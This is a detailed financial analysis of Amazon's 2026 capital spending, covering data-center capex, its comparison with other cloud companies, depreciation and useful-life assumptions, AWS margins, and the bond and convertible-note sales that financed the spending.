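The roughly $48 billion left in Amazon's plan for the fourth quarter looks low beside its recent spending.

| Cash capex ($bn) | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
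|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 34.2 | 38.5 | 128.3 |
| 2026 | 43.2 | 53.1 | 75.9 | 47.8 (implied) | 220 (plan) |
| Increase | 78% | 69% | 122% | 24% | 71% |

The implied fourth-quarter figure is 37% below the third quarter's, whereas in 2025 spending rose in every quarter. The drop looks much less unusual when the quarters are combined into halves. Capex in the first half of 2026 was 73% higher than a year earlier, and on Amazon's plan the second half would be 70% higher. This is consistent with some payments having fallen in the third quarter instead of the fourth.

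Overdue payments for earlier deliveries could have added to the third-quarter total. Amazon may also have paid early for memory or other scarce parts to secure supply, though this is speculation.

Timing is less likely to be the whole explanation if deliveries have kept growing by $10 billion a quarter, as they did in the first half. At that rate, about $84 billion of equipment would arrive in the fourth quarter. If Amazon paid only $48 billion, its unpaid bills would grow by about $36 billion in three months, compared with $25.9 billion in the nine months to June. So either deliveries are slowing, or unpaid bills will jump, or Amazon will spend more than it has forecast.

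In the fourth quarter of 2025, Amazon spent $38.5 billion, about 10% more than the $35.1 billion implied by its October forecast. Exceeding the forecast by the same proportion this year would bring the quarter to $52 billion and the year to $225 billion, which is still "about $220 billion". Matching the third quarter's spending would bring the year to $248 billion. That seems unlikely, since Amazon repeated its forecast four weeks into the quarter and would probably have known about an excess that large.

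Reports also differ on third-quarter spending. Amazon's cash capex was $75.9 billion, but some reports give $77.3 billion, which appears to be purchases before subtracting proceeds from property sales and incentives. The $1.4 billion difference is in line with earlier quarters. In the second quarter, for example, purchases were $54.2 billion and cash capex was $53.1 billion. Fitzgerald's figure is $78.7 billion because it includes equipment on finance leases. Only the $75.9 billion figure can be compared with the $220 billion plan.

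### Spending plans at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

Amazon has the largest plan of the four biggest spenders on data centers. Fitzgerald puts their combined plans at $720 billion to $740 billion, so Amazon's is about 30% of the total.

| Company | Plan at the start of 2026 | Plan in October | Third-quarter capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $78.7bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $51.4bn |
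| Microsoft | over $140bn (estimate) | $170bn | about $45bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn | $34.9bn |

The Microsoft figure for the third quarter is what remains of Fitzgerald's total of over $210 billion after subtracting the other three.

At the midpoint of each range, Alphabet's plan rose 11% over the year and Meta's rose 12%, close to Amazon's 10%. The same rise in memory prices at all three companies would produce similar increases, but growing demand for AI could also explain them, so the pattern supports Amazon's explanation but does not prove it. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it, which probably only postpones the spending.

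Alphabet spent $132 billion in the first nine months of the year and has $63 billion to $73 billion left in its plan for the fourth quarter. Meta has $49 billion to $59 billion left. If all the companies keep to their plans, Alphabet will spend more than Amazon in the fourth quarter, and Meta will spend about as much as Amazon or more. This reversal is another reason to suspect that Amazon made some payments in the third quarter that would normally have come later.

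The companies define capital spending differently. Amazon subtracts proceeds from sales and incentives and leaves finance leases out of its plan. Meta includes repayments on its finance leases, and Microsoft includes equipment it obtains through them. Microsoft's financial year also runs from July to June, so its yearly plan may cover different months. These differences are too small to move Amazon from the top, but they could change the order of companies with similar plans.

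Joint ventures can keep much more spending out of capex. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will lease the finished sites starting in 2028 and 2029. Meta's share of the construction cost is about $8 billion. Its partners will cover the other $33 billion, which will never appear in Meta's capex even though Meta will use the buildings.

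Alphabet's and Amazon's long-term commitments differ more than their yearly spending plans. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Amazon had $103.8 billion of unconditional purchase obligations at the end of March. The gap in what the two companies intend to buy is probably much smaller, because the figures are six months apart and Amazon's excludes orders it can generally cancel.

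High capital spending is reducing the four companies' free cash flow. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, when it also paid a European Commission fine and bought parts for computers it plans to sell. Meta's was also negative that quarter. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62.4 billion over the twelve months to September, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Excluding Amazon, whose free cash flow was negative, the total was about $105 billion.

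## Depreciation and why profit rose while free cash flow fell

Amazon spent $128.3 billion on property and equipment in 2025, all of which reduced free cash flow that year. Depreciation reduced profit by only $41.9 billion, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Depreciation of AMAZON COM INC*. The $86.4 billion difference more than accounts for the gap between Amazon's operating income of $80.0 billion and its free cash flow of $11.2 billion.

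### A $100 billion purchase every year

Amazon uses straight-line depreciation, which spreads an asset's cost evenly over its useful life, the number of years the company expects to use it. Suppose Amazon buys $100 billion of servers that it expects to use for five years. Free cash flow falls by $100 billion when it pays, and profit falls by $20 billion a year for five years. If it expects to use the servers for six years, the yearly charge is $16.7 billion.

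Now suppose it makes the same purchase at the start of every year.

| Year | Purchases ($bn) | Depreciation, five-year life ($bn) | Depreciation, six-year life ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 100 | 40.0 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 100 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 100 | 80.0 | 66.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| 6 | 100 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

With a five-year life, annual depreciation reaches annual spending in year 5. By then the company has paid out $200 billion more than it has charged against profit. Assuming a six-year life instead raises profit in each of the first five years, by $16.7 billion in year 5, but makes no difference to annual profit from year 6. Assuming too long a life therefore overstates profit most while a company is expanding.

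If purchases keep growing, depreciation stays below spending. With a five-year life and growth of 20% a year, it settles at 72% of each year's spending. At 71% growth, the rate Amazon plans for 2026, it would settle at 45%. If the company instead stopped buying after year 5, it would still record $80 billion of depreciation in year 6 and smaller amounts for three more years. Profit would then look worse than cash flow, the reverse of Amazon's position now.

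Tax deductions reduce the effect on cash. US rules let companies deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment from taxable profit immediately, even though their published accounts spread it over several years. At the federal rate of 21%, a $100 billion purchase could cut that year's tax by up to $21 billion. But Amazon can't save more tax than it would otherwise owe. Its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* show that it paid $8.3 billion of income tax in 2025, down from $12.3 billion in 2024. That leaves limited room for further savings.

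### Unfinished data centers

Depreciation starts when an asset is ready for use, so that its cost is charged in the years when it helps earn money. Until then, the cost of a half-built data center stays on the balance sheet as construction in progress. Amazon's construction in progress rose from $28.8 billion at the end of 2023 to $46.6 billion a year later and $71.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to Stock Analysis on Net's *Analysis of Property, Plant and Equipment*.

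None of that $71.7 billion had yet reduced profit through depreciation. Once the assets are finished, annual depreciation would rise by $1.8 billion if they were all buildings with 40-year lives, or by $14.3 billion if they were all servers with five-year lives. The true figure must lie between the two, and is probably well below $14.3 billion, since construction takes far longer than installing servers.

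### Amazon's depreciation in 2025 and 2026

Amazon's depreciation rose 31% in 2025 and was growing faster by the end of the year. It was $12.1 billion in the fourth quarter, up 37% from a year earlier, and $12.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 42%.

AWS accounted for three quarters of that last increase. Its depreciation rose 66%, from $4.4 billion to $7.3 billion, while its sales rose 28%.

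Amazon's cash flow statement combines depreciation with similar charges for leased assets and for video and music rights, which gives a rough idea of the trend in depreciation. In the second quarter, this total was about $4.8 billion higher than a year earlier, almost the same as the $4.7 billion increase in the first quarter. Second-quarter net purchases rose by $21.7 billion from a year earlier, so most of the surge in spending had still not reduced profit by June.

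### Useful lives and how Amazon has changed them

Amazon (2026) listed these useful lives in its annual report for 2025, along with the original cost of the assets it held at the end of that year.

| Asset | Useful life | Original cost ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings (cost includes land) | up to 40 years | 155.1 |
| Servers and networking equipment | 5 to 6 years | 172.5 |
| Heavy equipment | 10 to 13 years | 65.5 |
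| Other equipment, mostly for warehouses | 3 to 10 years | 63.4 |

Servers cost slightly more than land and buildings but produce several times as much depreciation because their useful lives are much shorter. The useful life Amazon estimates for servers therefore affects profit the most, and Amazon has changed that estimate three times since 2022. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* collects the details from Amazon's filings.

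| Start | Change | Depreciation that year | Net income that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Servers from 4 to 5 years, networking equipment from 5 to 6 | −$3.6bn | +$2.8bn |
| January 2024 | Servers from 5 to 6 years | −$3.2bn | +$2.5bn |
| January 2025 | Some servers and networking equipment from 6 to 5 years | +$1.4bn | −$1.0bn |

Amazon attributed the longer lives to continuous improvements in its hardware, software and data center designs, and the 2025 cut to "the increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. The cut added $217 million to depreciation in the first quarter of 2025 and about $510 million in the fourth, because Amazon had bought more of the equipment it covers.

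In the same month that it shortened those lives, Amazon lengthened the useful life of its heavy equipment, which supports its warehouses and data centers, from ten years to between ten and 13. The heavy equipment it owned at the time had originally cost $52.2 billion. Moving all of it from ten years to 13 would have lowered depreciation by about $1.2 billion a year, offsetting most of the $1.4 billion increase from the server change. Some equipment stayed at ten years, so the actual reduction was smaller.

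A company that changes a useful life spreads the remaining cost over the remaining years, without restating past profits. The later it shortens a useful life, the more it must charge in each remaining year. After two years on a six-year schedule, the $100 billion of servers would have $66.7 billion of cost left. If the company then decides that the servers will last only four years in total, it must charge $33.3 billion in each of the next two years, twice what it charged before. If it instead finds them worthless, it must write off the $66.7 billion at once.

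### The dispute over AI chips

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that the large cloud companies were overstating profit in this way. He pointed out that AI chips have a product cycle of two to three years, yet the companies had lengthened the useful lives they assume for their computing equipment. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Defenders of the longer assumptions reply that older chips still work and customers still rent them, often for less demanding jobs.

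An old chip is still worth running after a newer one comes out, as long as the rent it earns exceeds the cost of power, space and upkeep. The owner has already paid for the chip itself. The exception is a data center short of power, where an old chip may take up electricity that a newer one would use more efficiently.

New chips limit what customers will pay for old ones. In April, Jassy said that Trainium3, Amazon's latest AI chip, offered 30% to 40% better value for money than Trainium2, according to MarketBeat. If each generation is 35% better, a new one arrives every two years and rents adjust fully, the rent on a given chip would fall by about 14% a year, and its fifth-year rent would be 55% of its first-year rent. Five years could be the right life for such a chip, but equal yearly depreciation charges would still overstate early profits. On a $100 billion purchase, the first-year charge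 would be $26 billion if depreciation were proportional to rent, instead of $20 billion.

In June 2025 AWS announced cuts of up to 45% in the rental prices of several types of server with Nvidia chips, the kind of fall Burry's argument predicts. But in January 2026 it raised the price of reserving time on some of its Nvidia servers by about 15%, which is hard to reconcile with rapid obsolescence.

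Demand for older chips was still strong in 2026. Trainium2 was largely sold out in April, even though Trainium3 was already shipping. In October, Jassy said customers were taking up new capacity almost as soon as AWS installed it. But chips were in short supply, and in a shortage customers will rent almost any chip that works. This demand is weak evidence of what older chips will rent for in 2028 or 2029, after the data centers now under construction have opened.

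Evidence on retirements is also mixed. In the last quarter of 2024, Amazon retired some servers and networking equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million. Judging by its balance sheet, it appears to have retired relatively little in 2025. It charged $41.9 billion of depreciation that year, but the accumulated depreciation on property it still owned rose by $35.7 billion. Ignoring exchange rates, Amazon must have removed the difference, about $6.2 billion, from its books when it retired or sold assets. The same calculation for 2024 gives about $10.7 billion.

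Amazon has retired little equipment, which fits the view that old equipment stays useful, but much of what it owns is too new to show whether that view is right. The original cost of its servers and networking equipment rose by $59.3 billion in 2025, so at least a third of the year-end total was for equipment that had been in use for a year or less.

Amazon's decision to shorten the useful lives it assumes for equipment supports Burry on one point, that AI is making equipment age faster. His criticism also applies less to Amazon than to companies that only lengthened useful lives, since Amazon acted ten months before he made his argument. Even so, the five to six years Amazon now uses is longer than the four years it used for servers until the end of 2021.

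Burry seems right that reported profit depends heavily on how long equipment is assumed to last. Spread over five years, Amazon's $172.5 billion of servers and networking equipment would cost $34.5 billion a year. Over four years it would cost $8.6 billion more a year, equal to 8% of Amazon's operating income from October 2025 to September 2026. Over three years it would cost $23.0 billion more a year, or 22%. These figures are too high for the equipment Amazon had at the end of 2025, because some of it was already fully depreciated, but they leave out everything Amazon has bought since. The evidence so far does not show that five years is wrong for Amazon, and it can't show much until the big purchases of 2025 and 2026 are several years old.

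### The AWS margin

AWS's third-quarter operating margin of 38.6% is near the top of its recent range, from 24.0% in the first quarter of 2023 to 39.5% in the first quarter of 2025. Part of the increase between those dates came from an accounting change that spread the cost of servers over more years. The change lowered Amazon's depreciation by $897 million in the first quarter of 2024, mostly at AWS, where it added up to 3.6 percentage points to the operating margin.

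Splitting AWS's costs shows how it has absorbed the higher depreciation since then.

| Share of AWS sales | Depreciation | Other costs | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 11.3% | 51.0% | 37.6% |
| Q1 2025 | 15.0% | 45.5% | 39.5% |
| Q2 2025 | 15.7% | 51.4% | 32.9% |
| Q3 2025 | 17.1% | 48.2% | 34.6% |
| Q1 2026 | 19.4% | 43.0% | 37.7% |

Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, depreciation rose by eight percentage points as a share of sales. The margin barely changed because other costs fell by about as much. Staff and research costs don't have to grow in line with computing capacity, so AWS can spread them over more sales. These savings are limited, and other costs also vary from quarter to quarter. For example, Amazon's yearly pay cycle raises share-based pay costs in the second quarter.

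On the October 2025 earnings call, management warned that AWS margins would keep fluctuating because of depreciation from AI spending, according to VectorShift's summary. The margin has since risen from 34.6% to 38.6%. The warning may still prove right, since most of the 2026 equipment had not yet affected profit when AWS reported the higher margin.

### The energy-contract gain

AWS's margin was even higher in the second quarter, at 39.4%, helped by an accounting gain of about $600 million on Amazon's long-term contracts to buy electricity, some of which run for 20 years. If Amazon uses less power than it agreed to buy, it may settle the difference in cash, so accounting rules treat these contracts as derivatives (financial contracts whose value depends on the price of something else), and Amazon has to estimate their value every quarter. When expected electricity prices rise, a contract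 to buy at an agreed price becomes more valuable, and Amazon records the increase as operating income without receiving any cash.

In March, the contracts covered about 200 million megawatt-hours, with an average of 15 years left to run. A $600 million gain is therefore only about $3 per megawatt-hour. If the estimated value fell by $10 per megawatt-hour, the loss would be about $2 billion, more than 4% of AWS's third-quarter sales. Most of the electricity is due more than nine years from now, and there is little trading in power more than four to six years ahead. The value therefore depends largely on Amazon's own assumptions, and its quarterly changes are almost no use for judging how well AWS is doing.

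If the whole gain fell within AWS, the AWS margin without it would have been about 38.0% in the second quarter. The margin would then have risen slightly to 38.6% in the third quarter instead of falling, assuming that quarter had no similar gain.

VectorShift reports that Amazon as a whole also received about $600 million in tariff refunds in the second quarter. Without both items, the company's margin would have been 13.1% instead of 13.7%, which makes the rise to 13.9% in the third quarter look stronger.

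### How much of the record margin depreciation could absorb

Amazon expects fourth-quarter sales of $240 billion to $247 billion and operating income of $28.5 billion to $33.5 billion, according to Xinhua. The midpoints imply an operating margin of 12.7%, below the third quarter's 13.9% but above the 11.7% of a year earlier. Holiday shopping always raises the share of sales from the low-margin consumer business, so the drop from the third quarter does not by itself show heavier depreciation.

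Amazon expects to start treating some of Leo's satellite production and launch costs as capex in the fourth quarter, rather than expensing them immediately. This will raise operating income at first and lower it later through depreciation. Free cash flow won't change, because the same payments will move from operating costs to capex.

The $220 billion of capex planned for 2026 gives a rough idea of the depreciation to come. At the midpoints of the ranges estimated earlier, about $105 billion would go to servers and networking equipment for AWS, $57.5 billion to land, buildings and power for AWS, and $57.5 billion to everything else. If these last an average of five, 20 and ten years respectively, depreciation would be about $30 billion a year, or $7.4 billion a quarter, once everything was in use. Subtracting that from the third quarter's operating income, with sales unchanged, would reduce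 the 13.9% operating margin by 3.7 points, or a little over a quarter.

Sales would rise as well, because AWS is building the capacity to rent it out. In the first quarter of 2026, AWS's costs other than depreciation were 43% of sales, which left 57 cents of each dollar for depreciation and profit. If extra sales left the same share, AWS's quarterly sales would have to rise 28% from their third-quarter level to keep Amazon's operating income at $28.1 billion, and 37% to keep its operating margin at 13.9%.

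| Assumed life of the 2026 servers | Extra depreciation per quarter | Margin absorbed if sales don't grow | AWS growth needed to keep 13.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $6.5bn | 3.2 points | 33% |
| 5 years | $7.4bn | 3.7 points | 37% |
| 3 years | $10.9bn | 5.4 points | 55% |

Jassy projects that AWS will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, according to Amazon. If servers are depreciated over five years, that would be just enough to maintain the record margin. If AWS grew by only 20%, Amazon's margin would fall to about 12.3%. If AWS's other costs returned to 48% of sales, their level in the third quarter of 2025, the growth needed to maintain the record margin would rise from 37% to 42%.

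The estimate holds the consumer business constant and counts all of the 2026 equipment as new, although some was already in use by September. It also does not account for older equipment that will soon be fully depreciated. These simplifications overstate the extra charge, but the estimate also excludes the even higher spending Amazon expects in 2027.

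## Borrowing and how Amazon covers the gap

Cash from Amazon's operations paid for 80% of the property and equipment it bought in the twelve months to September 2026. The company covered the rest, and its purchases of stakes in other companies, by borrowing and spending some of the cash it already held. Between November 2025 and December 2026, it sold about $122 billion of bonds.

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. The borrower pays interest, usually at a fixed yearly rate, and repays the amount it borrowed, the principal, on an agreed date.

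### Cash, leases and bank credit

Amazon held $55.8 billion of cash on 30 September, according to OpenCapital, a website that takes its figures from company filings. Six months earlier it had $101.8 billion, according to OpenCapital's *Amazon AMZN Balance Sheet Statement*, so its cash fell by $46.0 billion. Amazon also raised about $41 billion from new bonds over those six months. Together, the bonds and the drop in cash provided about $87 billion, more than twice the free cash outflow of $41.2 billion. The other $46 billion or so probably went mostly to stakes, acquisitions, tradable securities and repayments of older debt. The cash figure excludes tradable securities, so any money Amazon moved into them is still available to it.

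Leases are a less visible source of finance. When Amazon leases a data center, the owner raises the money to build it and recovers the cost through rent. At the end of 2025, Amazon owed $131.4 billion in future payments on leases and similar contracts already in force, compared with $108.2 billion in principal and interest on its bonds. Both figures come from Amazon's annual filing, as reproduced in edgar.tools' *COMMITMENTS AND CONTINGENCIES*, and predate the company's 2026 bond sales.

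Amazon can also borrow for short periods. It may issue up to $30 billion of commercial paper, which is debt due within 397 days, and it has a $15 billion credit line with a group of banks until November 2028. It had no commercial paper outstanding at the end of 2025, according to the filing text on edgar.tools. The commercial paper limit and the credit line total $45 billion, more than the third quarter's $33.5 billion outflow. But companies often keep a credit line as a backup for their commercial paper, so Amazon may not want to use both in full. Short-term debt is also a poor match for a data center, because the debt may come due before the data center earns anything.

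### Bond sales since November 2025

| Sale | Amount | In US dollars | Repayment dates | Interest on fixed-rate notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $15.0bn | $15.0bn | 2028 to 2065 | 3.90% to 5.55% |
| March 2026 | $37.0bn | $37.0bn | 2028 to 2076 | 3.85% to 6.05% |
| March 2026 | €14.5bn | about $16.5bn | 2028 to 2064 | 2.80% to 4.85% |
| June 2026 | C$14.0bn | about $10bn | 2029 to 2056 | — |
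| July 2026 | $25.0bn | $25.0bn | 2029 to 2066 | 4.60% to 6.25% |
| September 2026 | £4.25bn | $5.8bn | 2029 to 2045 | 0.53 to 0.93 points above UK government bonds |
| December 2026 | $13.0bn, convertible | $13.0bn | 2030 | 0.75% |

The law firm Davis Polk advised the banks on four of these sales and published their terms in *Amazon.com $15 billion notes offering*, *Amazon.com $37 billion notes offering*, *Amazon.com €14.5 billion notes offering* and *Amazon.com $25 billion notes offering*. The dollar value of the euro sale is an estimate. Amazon raised $53.4 billion from long-term debt in the first quarter, about $16.5 billion more than it raised from the $37 billion sale of dollar notes. The table leaves out Amazon's borrowing in Swiss francs since the start of 2025.

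Amazon's November 2025 bond sale was its first in dollars for three years, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Sells $15 Billion in First U.S. Dollar Bonds in Three Years*. The sale closed on 20 November, as *Amazon closes $15 billion multi-tranche bond offering* (2025) reported, three weeks after Amazon forecast higher capital spending for 2026.

Selling bonds in several currencies gives Amazon access to investors who don't buy dollar bonds, or who already own plenty of Amazon's. The Canadian sale was the largest ever by a company in that currency, according to Stanciuc's *Amazon raises C$14 billion in record Canadian dollar bond sale* (2026), and beat a record Alphabet had set a month earlier. The euro notes due in 2035 pay 3.70%, while the dollar notes sold the same month and due in 2036 pay 4.875%. But Amazon has to repay the euro notes in euros, so if the euro rose 10% against the dollar,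 that debt would grow by about $1.65 billion. Amazon's European sales bring in euros, which offsets some of this risk.

Other large cloud companies were also borrowing heavily. Alphabet raised roughly $32 billion in the United States and Europe in February, and Oracle sold $25 billion of dollar notes, as Treasury & Risk (2026) reported. By early September, the group had issued more than $200 billion of debt in 2026, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Business Standard's *Amazon to raise over $5 bn in first sterling bond sale* (2026). Amazon's bond sales in the table up to then total about $94 billion, nearly half of that amount. The European Central Bank warned in September that these companies could crowd out other borrowers in the euro zone and raise their borrowing costs.

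### What the bonds cost

Amazon sold dollar notes with the same six terms in November, March and July, so their interest rates can be compared directly.

| Approximate term | November 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.90% | 4.00% | 4.60% |
| 5 years | 4.10% | 4.25% | 4.80% |
| 7 years | 4.35% | 4.55% | 5.10% |
| 10 years | 4.65% | 4.875% | 5.30% |
| 30 years | 5.45% | 5.80% | 6.10% |
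| 40 years | 5.55% | 5.95% | 6.25% |

Every rate rose by 0.65 to 0.75 percentage points in eight months, which adds $65 million to $75 million a year in interest on $10 billion of debt. The even rise looks like a general increase in interest rates. If investors had mainly become more worried about Amazon's distant future, rates on the longest notes would probably have risen most. Some of the increase may still be a higher premium on Amazon's debt.

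The fixed-rate dollar and euro notes cost Amazon about $4.3 billion a year in interest. If the Canadian-dollar, sterling and floating-rate notes cost 4.5% on average, interest on all the bonds sold from November 2025 to September 2026 is about $5.2 billion a year, or 5% of Amazon's operating income for the year to September.

Amazon's total interest bill is larger, because it also has older bonds and leases. OpenCapital puts Amazon's total debt on 30 September at $298.0 billion, which appears to include leases. At 5%, interest on that debt would be $14.9 billion a year, about a seventh of operating income. That estimate is probably too high, because Amazon sold many of its older bonds when rates were lower and already counts part of its lease costs as operating expenses.

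Operating cash flow is calculated after interest payments, but the latest figure, $168.3 billion, includes little of the interest on the new bonds. US corporate bonds usually pay interest twice a year, so by the end of September Amazon had probably paid none on the July notes, and it had made at most one payment on the March notes. A full year of interest will reduce operating cash flow by a few billion dollars more than the latest figure reflects.

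Of the $77 billion of ordinary dollar notes, $28 billion is not due until 2046 or later, while Amazon expects its servers to last five or six years. Amazon will pay $5.6 billion in interest over the life of the $2.25 billion of notes due in 2066, and it will still be paying long after it has scrapped everything it bought with the money, apart from some buildings and land. But the long repayment dates mean Amazon doesn't have to find new lenders each time it replaces its servers.

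### Weaker demand, and a last sale that wasn't

When a company sells bonds, its banks first suggest an interest premium over government bonds. If orders are plentiful, the banks cut the premium, and some investors then withdraw. Orders for Amazon's $15 billion bond sale in November 2025 peaked near $80 billion, Particle.news reported, and the premium on the 40-year notes fell from about 1.15 percentage points to 0.85.

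Orders for the $25 billion sale in July peaked at around $62 billion and then fell to about $41 billion, according to Stanciuc's *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn* (2026). Peak orders were 2.5 times the size of the sale, compared with 5.3 times in November. Orders for the sterling sale in September peaked at about £12 billion and ended at more than £10.65 billion, according to Sunil's *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first-ever sterling bond sale* (2026). Those totals are 2.8 and 2.5 times the £4.25 billion that Amazon raised. Orders fell by a smaller proportion than in July, but the sale was also much smaller.

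Alphabet's sterling sale in February had attracted far more demand than Amazon's. Gordon Shannon, a partner at the investment firm TwentyFour Asset Management, saw the difference as a sign that investors were concerned about sustained borrowing by the large cloud companies, and said "demand is not unlimited". Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence thought investors still had an appetite for "hundreds of billions more". Both can be right, since investors may demand a higher interest rate before they refuse to lend. At the time of the September sale, Amazon was paying less than one percentage point more than the British government to borrow, so investors evidently considered a default very unlikely. Its Canadian notes were rated investment grade, meaning the rating agencies judged the risk of default to be fairly low.

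Stanciuc also reported that Amazon had told the banks in July that it planned no more debt sales in 2026. Amazon then sold the sterling bonds in September and the convertible notes in December. The article is not a strong source, because the reported assurance was private and Stanciuc also called the July sale Amazon's biggest of the year, although the March dollar sale was 50% larger. Amazon may have meant only ordinary dollar bonds, in which case it has kept to that plan so far.

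If the assurance was broader, Amazon changed its plan quickly. Later in July, it increased its 2026 capital spending forecast by $20 billion, close to the $18.8 billion that the sterling and convertible sales together raised. That may be a coincidence, but a larger spending plan is an obvious reason to borrow again.

### The $13 billion convertible

On 1 December Amazon set the terms of a $13 billion sale of convertible notes to large institutions. A convertible note is a bond that its holder may exchange for the value of a fixed number of shares. Amazon had not sold any since the dot-com era, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Announces $13 Billion Convertible-Bond Sale for Debt, AI Infrastructure* (2026).

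Newsroom America's *Amazon Prices $13 Billion of 0.75% Convertible Senior Notes Due 2030* (2026) gives the terms of the notes. Each $1,000 note pays $7.50 of interest a year until 15 January 2030 and can be exchanged for the value of 2.9306 shares. That value exceeds the $1,000 principal only if Amazon's share price is above $341.23, which is 30% higher than its $262.48 close on the day the notes were priced. The 13 million notes correspond to 38.1 million shares, or about 0.35% of the company.

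If the holders convert, Amazon pays the principal in cash. It can pay anything above that in cash, shares or both. New shares would dilute existing shareholders, leaving each with a smaller part of the company.

To limit this, Amazon spent about $1.385 billion of the proceeds on a capped call. This option, bought from banks, pays Amazon when its share price is above the conversion price, but the payment stops growing once the share price reaches $524.96, exactly twice the closing price on 1 December. *Amazon closes a $13 billion convertible, due 2030* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) gives the same figure from Amazon's filings with the US securities regulator on 4 December, when the sale closed.

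The result depends on the share price in January 2030. This table assumes that the capped call covers all 38.1 million shares and starts to pay at $341.23, as such contracts normally do.

| Share price in January 2030 | $300 | $400 | $600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of 38.1 million shares | $11.4bn | $15.2bn | $22.9bn |
| Amazon owes the noteholders | $13.0bn | $15.2bn | $22.9bn |
| Capped call pays Amazon | nothing | $2.2bn | $7.0bn |
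| Amazon's net payment | $13.0bn | $13.0bn | $15.9bn |

At a share price of $300, the holders take their $1,000 back because the shares are worth only $879 per note. The capped call expires, and Amazon loses what it paid for it. At $400, the holders gain $2.2 billion, and the banks reimburse Amazon for all of it. At $600, the holders gain $9.9 billion. The banks cover the gain up to a share price of $524.96, and Amazon or its shareholders bear the remaining $2.9 billion. If Amazon paid that part in shares, it would issue about 4.8 million, adding very little to the nearly 11 billion it has.

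The buyers also have 13 days to order another $2 billion of notes, according to Newsroom America. If they order the full amount, the capped call will cost $1.598 billion.

### Why 0.75% is not the full cost

Interest on the notes is $97.5 million a year. At 4.60%, the rate on the three-year notes Amazon sold in July, borrowing $13 billion would cost $598 million a year. Investors accept about $500 million a year less because they also receive the right to share in a rise in Amazon's stock price.

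Amazon then bought back most of this right through a capped call. It received $12.96 billion after the buyers' discount and had about $11.6 billion left after paying for the capped call. It must repay $13.0 billion in just over three years, plus about $304 million of interest along the way. Borrowing $11.6 billion on those terms costs about 4.6% a year, the same as the July notes. Market rates may have changed between July and December, so the comparison is not exact, but the capped call cost roughly as much as Amazon saved on interest.

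| Yearly cost of the money at a final share price of | $300 | $400 | $600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the capped call | 0.9% | 6.1% | 20.6% |
| With the capped call | 4.6% | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The capped call works like insurance. It makes the borrowing more expensive if Amazon's shares do badly and much cheaper if they do well, and it recovers its cost if they end above about $383. Above $524.96, the convertible costs Amazon more than an ordinary bond, but its shareholders will have doubled their money and probably won't object to the extra cost.

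Amazon has not said why it chose a convertible that costs about as much as an ordinary bond. One reason may be that some funds specialise in convertibles, so the sale reached new lenders after the weaker demand in July. Another may be accounting, because US rules normally let a company charge the price of a capped call directly to shareholders' equity instead of recording it as interest. In that case Amazon will report interest of about $100 million a year on the notes, against a true cost of at least $530 million. The difference is tiny next to its $104 billion of operating income, but comparing the 0.75% rate with the rates on its other bonds would make the notes look much cheaper than they are.

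### "Borrowing to fund AI"

Press reports have regularly tied Amazon's bonds to AI. Stanciuc described the July money as earmarked for data centers and chips, and EconoTimes wrote that Amazon had named AI infrastructure among the uses of the convertible. Amazon itself describes the uses more broadly, as general corporate purposes that may include repaying debt, acquisitions, investments, working capital, investments in subsidiaries and capital expenditures, according to Morningstar's *Amazon Proposes $13 Billion Debt Offering* (2026). Second Order by TKN notes that the December filing names no data center, chip order or site.

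A bond's stated purpose is weak evidence of whether it funded AI spending. Money from bonds and money from customers go into the same accounts, so nobody can tell afterwards which paid for a server. A better test is whether Amazon would have borrowed if it had not been building for AI.

The phrase is fairly accurate by that test. If Amazon's purchases of property and equipment had stayed at the $115.9 billion of the year to September 2025, and its operating cash flow had still reached $168.3 billion, its free cash flow would have been positive, at $52.4 billion. Amazon attributes the increase in purchases primarily to AI. As those purchases grew, Amazon also went from repaying more debt than it borrowed in the year to June 2025 to borrowing a net $75.2 billion in the following year.

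The counterfactual overstates how much cash Amazon would have had left without the new data centers, because they produced some of the growth in operating cash.

Amazon borrowed well before the large equipment bills arrived, which also complicates the idea that bonds paid for data centers. Free cash flow was minus $7.6 billion in the year to June 2026, about a tenth of net borrowing. Most of the remaining borrowing matched acquisitions, stakes in other companies and an increase in cash. Amazon then spent much of the cash in the third quarter.

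Some of the stakes, especially the one in Anthropic, are also bets on AI. It is therefore reasonable to say that Amazon borrowed to fund AI, if that includes shares in AI companies. But the bondholders' money did not go straight into data centers, and the bondholders have no claim on them. The convertible notes, for instance, are unsecured, so no particular building or chip serves as collateral. They also rank behind the debts of Amazon's subsidiaries, whose creditors have first claim on the subsidiaries' assets.

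### Rising debt and rising operating cash

Jassy told investors in October that Amazon has the means to fund its plan, according to 鲍. Amazon's operating cash flow, which is very large and growing at 29% a year, supports his view, but its debt has been growing faster.

| $bn | 31 March 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total debt, apparently including leases | 232.7 | 298.0 | +28% |
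| Cash | 101.8 | 55.8 | −45% |
| Debt minus cash | 130.9 | 242.2 | +85% |
| Operating cash flow, previous twelve months | 148.5 | 168.3 | +13% |
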